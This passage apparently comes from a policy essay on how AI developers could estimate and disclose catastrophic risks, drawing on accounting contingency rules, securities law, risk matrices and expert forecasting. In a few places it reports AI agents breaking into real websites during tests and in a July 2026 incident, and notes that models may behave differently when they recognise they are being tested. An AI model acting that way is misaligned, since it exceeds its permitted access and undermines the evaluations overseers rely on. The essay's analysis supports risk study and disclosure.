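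Under Friedman's proposal, shared residual liability, if a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Each would pay according to how risky it was, based on measures such as its computing power and AI revenue. Friedman takes the idea from the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails.

If five other developers were also worth $1 trillion each, they and the company that caused the catastrophe could together pay at most $6 trillion. The industry's expected loss from that company's models would rise from $10 billion to $60 billion a year, which is 30 percent of the expected harm. That is a large improvement, but $14 trillion of the victims' $20 trillion in losses would still go uncompensated.

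Each of the five could go bankrupt because of a rival's mistake, so each would also have a financial reason to watch the others. Friedman expects developers to share safety tools, agree on standards and check one another's work. They would also want much better disclosure from each other.

To keep developers from taking more risks because their competitors would pay part of the bill, Friedman would make the competitors pay only after the responsible company has exhausted its own resources. That company would then lose as much as it would without the scheme. He recognizes an exception, since society might not want to bankrupt a developer that was close to an important safety discovery. He also accepts that the scheme would achieve little if courts rarely held developers liable.

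### Reporting harm to other people

Companies could also report harm to the public that they would not have to pay for. The European Sustainability Reporting Standards, which the EU adopted in 2023, require this from the companies they cover. A company reports a matter if it could significantly affect the company's finances, or if it involves a significant effect the company could have on people or the environment. The EU calls this *double materiality*.

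Under these standards, a company judges the severity of a harm by how grave it is, how widespread it is and how hard it would be to put right. For harms that have not happened yet, it also considers likelihood, but severity takes precedence where human rights are at stake. The accounting approach is nearly the opposite, because a company considers likelihood first and can usually ignore a remote loss, however severe. The deaths of millions of people would rank at the top on all three measures of severity, regardless of the effect on the developer's share price.

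The EU has been cutting back the system. In December 2025 its lawmakers agreed to limit the reporting duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in annual revenue. That month its advisory body, EFRAG, delivered simplified draft standards that kept double materiality. Even the original version does not require companies to put a probability on each harm, so a developer could describe a possible catastrophe as severe without saying how likely it is.

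Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, proposes something similar for Anthropic. He complains that the prospectus covers AI's risks to Anthropic's shareholders but not the risks Anthropic's products pose to everyone else. He suggests a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", that would describe, for example, who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

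The idea has some basis in law. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance its shareholders' interests against a wider public benefit. Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct materially affects. Ordinary corporations have no such duty, so this argument would not work for every developer.

Chakravorti draws on a register of 103 AI risks that he assembled with the charity Oxfam. The register ranks the risks by severity and identifies who was harmed and whether remedies are ready. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a doctor in Poland whose skills declined from relying on an algorithm. These harms have identifiable victims. For a catastrophe that has not happened, a Public Risk Statement would need estimates of likelihood and severity as well as a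 record of past harms.

The case against putting any of this in the financial statements is that investors need them for a different purpose. When the SEC (1973) endorsed the new FASB, it expected the board's conclusions to "promote the interests of investors". Investors and lenders want to know what a company owns, owes and earns. If the company in the example recorded $200 billion of expected public harm every year, its accounts would show insolvency within about five years, even if it had paid all its bills and no catastrophe had occurred. Investors could no longer tell a debt the company must pay from a harm it may never have to pay for.

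Investors may have good reasons to read about public harm. A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies would lose far more from a $20 trillion catastrophe than its stake in one AI developer, and its members would be among the victims. Chakravorti also argues that costs to outsiders may eventually fall on Anthropic's shareholders, for example if customers discover that their productivity gains depended on poor oversight. But investors can read about these harms in a separate document.

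Keeping the public risk report separate from the financial statements would preserve the meaning of the accounts and let the developer describe the harm more freely. The report could cover models the company has not trained yet, and it could count deaths and injuries instead of converting them into dollars. The financial statements would still cover the lawsuits, fines and settlements the company may face.

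## Why a likelihood scale leaves out rare, severe losses

Accounting rules normally let a company omit a remote loss, however large it is. A developer that used the accounting categories could therefore leave out most catastrophes, even in a separate public risk report.

### Two lawsuits against a trillion-dollar company

Suppose an AI developer is worth $1 trillion but earns only $1 billion a year, and it faces two lawsuits over past events. Its lawyers see a 30 percent chance of losing a contract dispute, which would cost $100 million. They see a 0.5 percent chance of losing a mass injury case, which would cost the company everything it has. The expected losses are:

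Contract dispute: 30% × $100 million = $30 million

Injury case: 0.5% × $1 trillion = $5 billion

The company must disclose the contract dispute, because a loss is reasonably possible and would equal a tenth of a year's profit. It may omit the injury case, although the expected loss is more than 160 times as large. The injury case's half-percent chance of loss counts as remote under every interpretation of the term that researchers have found among auditors and lenders, and a larger claim would not change that.

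This order of questions is reasonable for ordinary lawsuits. A company facing 200 small suits, each with a 0.5 percent chance of succeeding, would expect to lose one, and investors would gain little from reading about the other 199. The reasoning fails when a single loss would end the company, because the company would have no later cases to average that loss over.

### Where accountants already count unlikely losses

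FAS 5 itself made an exception for guarantees. A company that guarantees someone else's debt must disclose the guarantee even if it will almost certainly never have to pay. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, the FASB expanded the rule, and companies must now generally also disclose the most they could have to pay. If an AI developer guarantees a $2 billion loan to the builder of its data center, investors learn about the $2 billion even when the builder is in excellent financial health.

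This works well because the loan contract sets the maximum. A developer would have to estimate the cost of an AI catastrophe, since no contract sets it.

Unlikely losses also count wherever US rules call for fair value. Deloitte says a company measuring a liability at fair value must consider events that are less than probable. The injury case would then appear on the balance sheet at roughly $5 billion or more, since anyone who took it over would want to be paid at least the expected loss. Lenders likewise record expected losses on their loans before those losses become probable. Ignoring remote losses is therefore a choice the FASB made for contingencies rather than a general rule of accounting.

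### The drafts of 2008 and 2010

In 2007 the FASB began reconsidering that choice, after investors complained that contingency notes provided too little information and provided it too late. That year the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, surveyed its members, who rated information about litigation losses 4.0 out of 5 for importance and 3.1 for quality.

The FASB's first draft, published in June 2008, would have required a company to disclose a remote loss if it expected the matter to be resolved within a year and the loss could have a "severe impact". *Raising the Volume on the Remote* (Moss and Sachtleben, 2010) explains that US accounting defines a severe impact as a "significant financially disruptive effect" on a company's normal functioning. This threshold is higher than materiality, but it includes losses that are less than catastrophic.

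Lawyers and accountants read the draft differently on losses for which nobody had made a claim. Cleary Gottlieb's *FASB Proposes Significant Expansion of Disclosure Requirements for Loss Contingencies* says the draft covered severe losses even if no claim was likely, while Moss and Sachtleben list the rule on unasserted claims as unchanged. On Cleary Gottlieb's reading, a developer whose model weights had been stolen could not have withheld disclosure just because no victim had made a claim. But it could have used the one-year limit to avoid disclosure, because nobody can say when the danger from stolen weights will end.

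The FASB dropped the one-year limit in its second draft, in July 2010, but applied the rule on remote losses only to claims that someone had already made. Under the new test, quoted by Deloitte, management would have decided whether disclosure was needed to inform readers about "vulnerability to a potential severe impact". According to Mondaq's *FASB Deliberations Return to Litigation Contingency Disclosures* (2010), the FASB suggested weighing the effect on operations, the cost of the defense and the demands on managers' time. The amount a plaintiff demanded would also count, but would not necessarily determine whether to disclose.

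| | Current rule | 2008 draft | 2010 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a company discloses a remote loss | Normally never | A severe impact is possible and the matter should end within a year | Readers need to know about a possible severe impact |
| Does someone have to have made a claim? | Not applicable | Interpretations differed | Yes |
| Amount disclosed | None | The sum claimed or, failing that, the maximum exposure | Public figures such as the sum claimed, but no estimate of the likely range |
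| The trillion-dollar injury case | May be omitted | Disclosed only if it should end within a year | Very probably disclosed |

### Opponents and supporters

Over 90 percent of the written responses to the 2008 draft were critical, according to Governance Intelligence. Many companies and lawyers feared that the new disclosures would help plaintiffs. They also raised objections that would apply to disclosing remote losses even if plaintiffs could not use the information.

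SIFMA, the trade association for securities firms and banks, argued in *Exposure Draft, Disclosure of Certain Loss Contingencies* (2008) that lawsuits offer no statistical baseline for predicting outcomes, since two cases over the same product can end very differently in two courts of the same state. It added that a company cannot know whether a case will end within a year, because the judge controls the schedule.

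The Association of Corporate Counsel, which represents in-house lawyers, worried about very large claims with little chance of success. Financial Executives' *Legal Community Raises Alarm On FAS 5, Contingencies* (2008) quotes its warning that disclosing such a suit would "inflict immediate injury on the company and its shareholders". A plaintiff could threaten an enormous suit and then drop it in exchange for an undeserved settlement. This is a good objection to any rule that measures a loss by what the plaintiff demands. It is a much weaker objection to catastrophic risk reports, because the developer chooses the scenarios and no opponent can inflate them.

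Investors were the main supporters of disclosing severe near-term losses regardless of their likelihood. The CFA Institute endorsed the idea in *Exposure Draft Disclosure of Certain Loss Contingencies* (2008), and wanted companies to say what cash they could draw on if such a loss occurred. Investors could then decide whether to include the loss in their analysis. The institute expected little extra cost, since a well-run company should already have the information.

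A lawyer for the Investor Environmental Health Network wanted to go further. In Corporate Disclosure Alert's *A win-win solution for liability disclosure?* (2008), he proposed that companies disclose every severe remote loss, however long it might take to resolve, but describe the longer-term ones without figures. He cited asbestos and subprime lending as dangers that managers had wrongly thought improbable. Lehman Brothers, one of the 20 firms on the SIFMA committee that had opposed the draft, filed for bankruptcy on the date of the post, September 15, 2008, though not because of a lawsuit.

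Removing the one-year limit makes sense for asbestos, which can take decades to cause disease, and for AI models that may become dangerous only later. Leaving out the figures is harder to defend, because if a developer wrote only "remote but severe", readers could not tell whether the chance was one in 50 or one in a million, though they would still learn more than they do from Anthropic's risk factors.

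### Why the FASB gave up

The second draft drew more than 350 comment letters, up from about 240 for the first, and the great majority again opposed it. On July 9, 2012, the FASB voted five to two to end the project, according to Cahill's *FASB Votes to Remove the Loss Contingencies Disclosure Project from its Agenda*. The majority thought companies' notes had improved since the SEC began scrutinizing them more closely. The FASB said it expected more from robust compliance than from additional standard setting, according to Accounting Today's *FASB Cancels Loss Contingencies Disclosure Project*. The two dissenters wanted to continue the project and give companies more guidance on describing losses in words, according to Gibson Dunn's *FASB Votes Against Continuing Loss Contingency Disclosure Reform Project* (2012).

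Companies often left out estimates of reasonably possible losses that the rules already required, so better compliance could improve those disclosures, but it could do almost nothing for remote losses, which the rules usually don't require companies to disclose. The FASB's stated reason for stopping therefore did not address rare, severe losses.

### Weighing probability against magnitude

US securities law has a different test. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court heard a case against Basic, a manufacturer that had publicly denied three times that it was discussing a merger. It was in fact talking to Combustion Engineering, which then agreed to buy it for $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold before the deal sued. Basic argued that merger talks did not matter to investors until the companies had agreed on price and structure.

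The Court rejected that cut-off and held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on "both the indicated probability that the event will occur and the anticipated magnitude". It approved an earlier judge's reasoning that a takeover is the most important event in a small company's life, "to-wit, its death", so takeover talks can matter at an early stage even though most fail. On this approach, a large enough loss can make up for a low probability, and the injury case could easily matter more to an investor than the contract dispute.

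The test decides only whether a fact is material; the Court treated the duty to disclose as a separate question. A developer that assured investors its models were harmless, while privately putting the chance of a ruinous accident at 0.5 percent, would have good reason to fear liability under *Basic*. A developer that said nothing might be safe, unless another rule required disclosure or its silence made another of its statements misleading. The test also covers harm to the public only if that harm would affect investors' decisions.

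Opponents of the FASB's first draft cited *Basic* too. In *ABA Urges FASB US Litigation Differs Don't Amend SFAS 5* (Corporate Counsel Business Journal), the chair of an American Bar Association task force argued that many lawyers had long considered remote events immaterial, even if they could have a major impact, and that the Court's test supported this view. But the Court described weighing an event's likelihood together with the size of its impact, so low likelihood alone doesn't make an event immaterial.

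The SEC declined to adopt the *Basic* test for the "management's discussion and analysis", the part of a company's filings where executives explain its results and the trends they know about. *Management's Discussion and Analysis, Selected Financial Data, and Supplementary Financial Information* (2021) attributes the decision partly to concern that companies might have to discuss matters "large in potential magnitude but low in probability". The SEC added that the test came from a case about a merger, where people can readily estimate the odds and timing. It kept a threshold of "reasonably likely", which excludes remote events.

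However, the SEC does not let managers treat a risk as remote just because they cannot assess how likely it is. They should still disclose a known uncertainty if its effect would probably be material and a reasonable investor would want the information. This rule would be useful for AI, because a developer that cannot tell whether a risk's probability is 0.01 percent or 10 percent has no basis for calling it remote.

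### When many remote risks add up

*IFRS S1*, the first standard from the International Sustainability Standards Board, a sister body of the IASB, was issued in 2023. It requires a company to consider whether low-probability, high-impact outcomes are material, either alone or together, although likely events with large effects are the most obvious candidates for disclosure. The board gives the example of a supply chain that several events could disrupt. Each event may be too unlikely to mention, while the combined risk of disruption is worth reporting.

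The same arithmetic could matter for AI. Suppose a developer identifies ten independent ways in which its models could cause a catastrophe over 20 years, each with a 2 percent chance. The chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

Each route is remote by the auditors' average cut-off of 16 percent, but together they make the catastrophe reasonably possible. A developer could therefore leave a catastrophe out of its disclosures by dividing it into enough scenarios. Real risks are rarely independent, and the total is lower when routes tend to occur together, but the developer should still have to combine their probabilities.

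IFRS S1 is a partial answer because it covers only risks that could affect the company's own prospects. It also leaves the company to decide when an unlikely outcome is severe enough to report.

### Grading severity and likelihood together

Safety engineers often use a risk matrix, a grid that combines a severity grade with a likelihood grade. The US Department of Defense publishes a well-known example in its system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*:

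| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A remote catastrophe gets the same grade as a frequent marginal accident, and no catastrophic hazard falls below "medium" unless engineers eliminate it. An accountant could leave the remote catastrophe out of the disclosures.

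But the grid's severity categories are too broad, especially the highest one. The Department of Defense counts any loss of $10 million or more as catastrophic, so a wrecked aircraft and a $20 trillion disaster fall in the same column. A developer would need several more columns to separate them.

A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose one has a "high" likelihood band that starts at 10 percent and a "medium" band just below it, and puts any loss between $1 billion and $100 billion in one severity band. An 11 percent chance of losing $1.1 billion gets a higher grade than a 9 percent chance of losing $90 billion:

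11% × $1.1 billion = $121 million

9% × $90 billion = $8.1 billion

The lower-graded risk has an expected loss 67 times that of the higher-graded one. Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can do worse than random choice when the most severe events are also the rarest. AI harms probably follow roughly that pattern. A matrix is better than the accounting scale for deciding which risks to mention, but developers should not rely on it to rank them.

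### "Speculative and remote", but possibly catastrophic

California lawmakers faced this problem before they passed SB 53. In *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a hearing that May, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the risks of frontier models as "speculative and remote" for the moment. It contrasted them with the "concrete, common risks" of the simpler systems that companies use to screen job applicants and tenants. But it added that the consequences "may be catastrophic or even existential", and asked how the legislature should weigh them.

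An accountant who classes a risk as remote usually doesn't need to ask how severe the loss would be. The legislature defined catastrophic risk by its severity, without setting a minimum probability.

The committee called the risk both "remote", which means unlikely, and "speculative", which means that the evidence is thin. If the evidence was thin, the committee could not have been very confident that the risk was remote. The description is also out of date, since Anthropic has now disclosed that its models hacked real websites during tests.

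### Would readers drown in far-fetched scenarios?

The obvious objection to dropping the remote cut-off is that almost anything might happen, so companies could end up disclosing too many risks for readers to use. In *Basic*, the Supreme Court repeated an earlier warning about burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". SIFMA's *Exposure Draft, Proposed Accounting Standards Update, Contingencies (Topic 450)* (2010) predicted that readers would have to sift through many speculative disclosures.

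The concern about overloading readers is legitimate, but a likelihood cut-off in the contingency note has not prevented excessive disclosure, as the length of Anthropic's risk factors shows. Readers can cope with a list of four catastrophic risks. Anthropic's February risk report graded four threats, and the EU's code of practice names four risks that developers must always consider.

A severity floor like California's would exclude most trivial matters but not far-fetched ones, since anyone can imagine a way for AI to cause a catastrophe. The developer would therefore also need some evidence for the route to harm, such as a test in which a model showed the necessary capability or got around a safeguard. This requirement could miss a danger that no test had yet revealed, so the developer should also report serious gaps in its testing.

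The limits in the FASB's drafts would work badly for catastrophic AI risk, because a one-year limit would exclude most risks from future models, and a requirement that someone has already made a claim would exclude every catastrophe that has not happened.

Another option is to let the likelihood cut-off fall as the harm grows. If a regulator wanted to hear about any risk with an expected harm above $100 million a year, the cut-off would be:

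minimum annual likelihood = $100 million ÷ size of the harm

| Harm | Lowest annual likelihood that requires disclosure |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 10,000 |
| $20 trillion | 1 in 200,000 |

This puts the balance from *Basic* into numbers, and it would exclude a $20 trillion disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance. But to apply it, a developer would have to tell a one-in-100,000 risk from a one-in-a-million risk, and it would have an interest in choosing the smaller number. A severity floor combined with evidence of a route to harm doesn't require that precision, so it is the more practical test for disclosure.

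## Whether AI catastrophe can be estimated without comparable cases

A developer that has decided which catastrophic risks to report still has to say how likely they are. Many people doubt that anyone can do this, because no AI catastrophe has ever happened. Their argument runs:

1. To judge how likely an event is, people need a *reference class*, a set of comparable past cases that shows how often such events happen.
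2. AI catastrophe has no reference class.
3. Therefore nobody can estimate how likely it is or place it in a category such as "remote".

### Warranty claims and lawsuits

Even for ordinary events, a probability estimated from past cases depends on which cases are counted. The logician John Venn pointed out in 1866 that any event belongs to many classes. Suppose an author sues an AI developer over copyright, and plaintiffs have won half of all copyright trials, a third of those against technology companies, and both trials over AI training. These records would put the author's chance at 50, 33 or 100 percent, and the statistics do not show which figure to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

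Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, recommended estimating an event's probability from the narrowest class of cases with reliable statistics. But narrowing the class leaves fewer cases, and the narrowest class contains only the event itself. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the problem arises under all the leading interpretations of probability, including versions that treat probabilities as degrees of belief.

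Car insurers show that a risk can be estimated from an imperfect reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that an insurer's estimate of accident risk might vary by 20 percent depending on which past data it uses, which is good enough to set a premium. They treat comparability as a matter of degree and put human extinction from AI at the least comparable end of the scale.

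Accountants already classify both losses that have many comparable cases and losses that have few. A company that sells thousands of goods under warranty only needs to estimate the total repairs correctly. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that making many predictions at once eases the problem of choosing comparable cases in this way, although statistics alone cannot settle the right probability for a single case. A company facing one unusual lawsuit has no such total and must rely on its lawyers' judgment. Companies have nevertheless sorted their lawsuits into the three categories since 1975.

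Judging likelihood therefore doesn't require a frequency, at least in accounting. The weaker claim that it requires feedback from similar cases is harder to dismiss. Lawyers have seen many other cases end, and a lawyer who is always too optimistic will eventually find out. Nobody gets that kind of feedback on AI catastrophes, so it matters how much other relevant experience people have.

### What four years without a catastrophe prove

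The lack of an AI catastrophe so far reassures some people, but it is only weak evidence that the risk is small. Hundreds of millions of people have used AI models, but only for a few years.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the record of widespread use is about four years long. If the annual risk of catastrophe is a constant *r*, the chance of *n* clean years in a row is (1 − r)^n. A standard way to find an upper limit for *r* is to ask how high it could be while still leaving a 5 percent chance of such a record:

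(1 − r)^n = 0.05

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For four years, this gives about 53 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the record alone cannot rule out any annual risk from zero up to that figure, but this does not mean that the risk is near 53 percent a year.

| Years without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound on the annual risk |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

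A developer relying only on its clean record would need 18 years to bring the bound below 16 percent, the auditors' average cut-off for "remote", and almost three centuries to bring it below 1 percent.

Counting conversations instead of years doesn't lower the upper bound on next year's risk. If people have a billion conversations with AI models every year, four years without a catastrophe make four billion conversations, and the upper bound is about 0.75 catastrophes per billion conversations. With another billion conversations next year, the bound on that year's risk is again about 53 percent. If usage grows, the bound is higher.

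The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same, which is too generous to developers. The models of 2023 could do much less than those of 2026, so their safety is weak evidence about their successors, and a model released last month has only one month of safe use behind it. The commentator titotal similarly argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a count of deaths from AI would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but would describe today's technology, while most of the worry is about future systems.

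### Incidents and near misses

Researchers can sometimes use the frequency of small events to estimate the frequency of larger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often an asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe will strike. Nobody has found a comparable relationship between minor AI accidents and major ones.

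Databases of AI incidents exist, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 experts identified several weaknesses in such records. Developers may publicize successes and leave out failures. Entries often don't explain which AI capability was involved, or how much of the harm a person would have caused without AI. Estimates of the damage vary widely between sources, which makes it difficult to test a risk model against past events.

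Some threats have much better records than others. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), experts on cyberattacks can consult decades of breach reports and vulnerability databases, but experts on biological weapons have no similar record and must reason about attacks that have never occurred. Some AI threats therefore have at least a partial reference class. An AI-assisted cyberattack can be compared with many past cyberattacks, although none of them was a catastrophe on the scale that worries AI researchers most.

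Near misses could add information. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analyzed them since 1979 under its Accident Sequence Precursor program. When a pump fails or a plant loses outside power, analysts calculate the chance that the event would have gone on to damage the reactor core, given the safeguards that were still working. They count the event as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million.

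Suppose a group of reactors runs for a combined 1,000 years without an accident. During that time it has one event with a 1 in 100 chance of core damage and 20 events with a 1 in 10,000 chance each:

(1 × 0.01) + (20 × 0.0001) = 0.012 expected accidents

0.012 ÷ 1,000 = 1.2 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years

The clean record alone would give an upper bound of about 300 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, so the near misses are far more informative.

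The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents looks like a precursor in this sense. To score it, an analyst would need to estimate the chance that similar behavior would have led to mass harm if a few more things had gone wrong. Nuclear engineers can estimate this for a reactor because they know which barriers remain and roughly how often each one fails. Jackson and colleagues trace the method to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a core accident down into smaller failures and estimated the probability of each. The method assumes that engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which is hard to do for a language model because people use it for almost anything and cannot easily inspect how it reaches its decisions.

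AI developers can still count near misses and see whether they are becoming more common, as long as they adjust for how much effort they put into finding them. Anthropic found its own break-ins only when it reviewed its records, so a rise in reported incidents could partly reflect better monitoring. But nobody can yet turn the count into a probability of catastrophe.

### From capability tests to risk models

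Developers have much more data on what their models can do than on catastrophes. They test whether a model can find software flaws or answer questions about dangerous viruses, and they can repeat the tests on every new version. But Jackson and colleagues explain that a good score shows only that a capability exists, not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would result. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

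A risk model tries to fill the gap between the capability and the harm. The research group SaferAI has built some of the most detailed examples. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out its method, which relies on expert judgment because historical data are scarce. Its intended scope is all four threats that the EU's code of practice names. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack, including phishing, ransomware and espionage. For each kind, they calculate:

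expected annual damage = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

They first estimate these four quantities for attackers without AI, and then for attackers whose AI can solve specified test problems. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attacks a year, succeed 5 percent of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attacks per group to 25, the success rate to 8 percent and the damage per success to $1.2 million, the expected damage nearly triples to $288 million a year.

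Experts have to supply many of the figures. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert had to provide about 50 estimates, with a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. Using a version of the Delphi method, the experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and revised their answers.

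Because the process was so slow, Murray and colleagues also asked a language model to play five different cybersecurity experts. Its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. These differences compounded in the formula, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the model's.

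The results suggested that the AI available in late 2025 increased the expected damage from seven of the nine attacks and reduced it for the other two. Murray and colleagues think the reductions were partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the no-AI estimates, which cut off the rare, very expensive attacks and lowered the average. The same mistake would be much more serious in a model of catastrophe, where nearly all the expected harm comes from rare events.

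A risk estimate also depends on how the model connects the steps. Suppose an attack needs five steps and each has a 10 percent chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. But an attacker skilled enough to complete the first step is probably good at the others. If each later step then has a 50 percent chance, the overall chance is 0.1 × 0.5^4, or 1 in 160. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. Murray and colleagues avoid part of the problem by asking for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded.

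Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They publish the figures so that experts can find the step they disagree with. This is a good reason to publish a risk model even when its total is unreliable, and a grade such as "low" does not let outsiders find such a step.

Relying on expert judgment has a precedent. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of nuclear plants. But nuclear experts can base their judgments on decades of operating data. AI risk modelers are still debating the basics, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what counts as the "state of the art" that the EU's code requires. They describe a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues that traces the paths from a model's capabilities to harm and gives a risk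 band instead of an exact probability. A band is closer to the categories accountants use and is a more realistic first target for a developer.

### What forecasting panels have found

Another approach is to ask many informed people for the overall probability. The best-known early attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on particular threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and world affairs. The organizers rewarded participants for persuading one another.

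The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The middle half of the AI experts' answers ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

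The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a 2023 follow-up with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent. By the auditors' cut-offs, the concerned group's estimate makes the risk reasonably possible, while the skeptics' estimate makes it remote.

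The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's short-term questions that now have answers. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. The superforecasters were further off and also less worried about extinction. This is little reason to prefer the experts' estimate of extinction risk, however, because individual participants' short-term accuracy did not correlate significantly with their views on long-term risk.

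Newer surveys cover shorter periods and less extreme harms. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it involved more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. Assuming organizations took no further AI-specific measures, the experts gave 18 of 24 types of risk at least a 10 percent chance of causing such an outcome within five years. Dangerous capabilities had the highest figure, 21.5 percent, which fell to about 12 percent if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions.

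For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters in May and June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08 percent if AI progress is slow and 1 percent if it is rapid. For a catastrophe by 2100, the figures were 2 and 10 percent.

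| Study and group | Outcome | Period | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | Human extinction from AI | To 2100 | 3% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Human extinction from AI | To 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2025 Delphi study, experts | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or similar, from dangerous capabilities | 5 years | 21.5% |
| 2026 panel, experts | Over 10% of people killed, with rapid AI progress | To 2030 | 1% |
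| 2026 panel, experts | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | To 2050 | 62% |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from different definitions of catastrophe. Killing 10 percent of humanity would mean about 800 million deaths, whereas a very costly cyberattack could cause $100 billion in losses without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues give this as one reason their results differ from those of forecasting tournaments. They also warn that their figures summarize expert beliefs, not measured frequencies.

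The 62 percent estimate matters most for laws such as California's SB 53, which has a similar threshold for deaths. The estimate covers every AI system in the world, so a single developer cannot copy it unchanged into a risk report. If one developer's models accounted for a fifth of the total risk, and the risks from different developers were independent, the probability for that developer would be 1 − 0.38^(1/5), or about 18 percent by 2050, slightly above the auditors' cut-off for "remote".

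Different definitions cannot explain all the disagreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares language models with 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question. The researchers' median was 5 percent, but the middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 percent, which covers all three accounting categories. The language models' answers were mostly about 10 percent. A developer should not treat that agreement as better evidence, because the models were probably trained on much the same text and may be repeating the same published guesses.

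### What a wide range can settle

These methods do not give a precise probability, and serious estimates vary enormously. But a rough estimate can be enough to choose an accounting category, because each category covers a wide range of probabilities. The argument therefore does not show that nobody can estimate the likelihood or choose a category. Suppose a developer's evidence supports only an estimate of 0.5 to 12 percent over five years. The top of the range is 24 times the bottom, but the whole range is "remote" by the auditors' cut-offs. If the range were 5 to 30 percent, the developer could rule out "probable" and explain that the evidence does not settle whether the risk is remote or reasonably possible.

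People also know more about what changes the risk than about how large it is. In written comments, optimists and pessimists on the 2026 panel agreed that faster AI progress would make a catastrophe more likely, because governments and the public would have less time to adapt. In the Delphi study, the experts expected precautions to reduce the severity of all 24 risks. Someone with no information would have no reason to think that either factor mattered.

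The argument also conflates likelihood with amount, which accountants judge separately. A developer may have no idea whether an AI disaster would cost $10 billion or $10 trillion and still have good evidence that it is less than likely.

### When a safety argument may be wrong

Very small estimates need extra care because they are correct only if the risk model behind them is sound. A developer with a flawed model might calculate a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe and call the risk remote.

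Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The developer has calculated only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe if it is:

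P(X) = (0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000101

The total is about one in 10,000, or 100 times the developer's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Lowering the developer's figure from one in a million to one in a billion would barely change the total.

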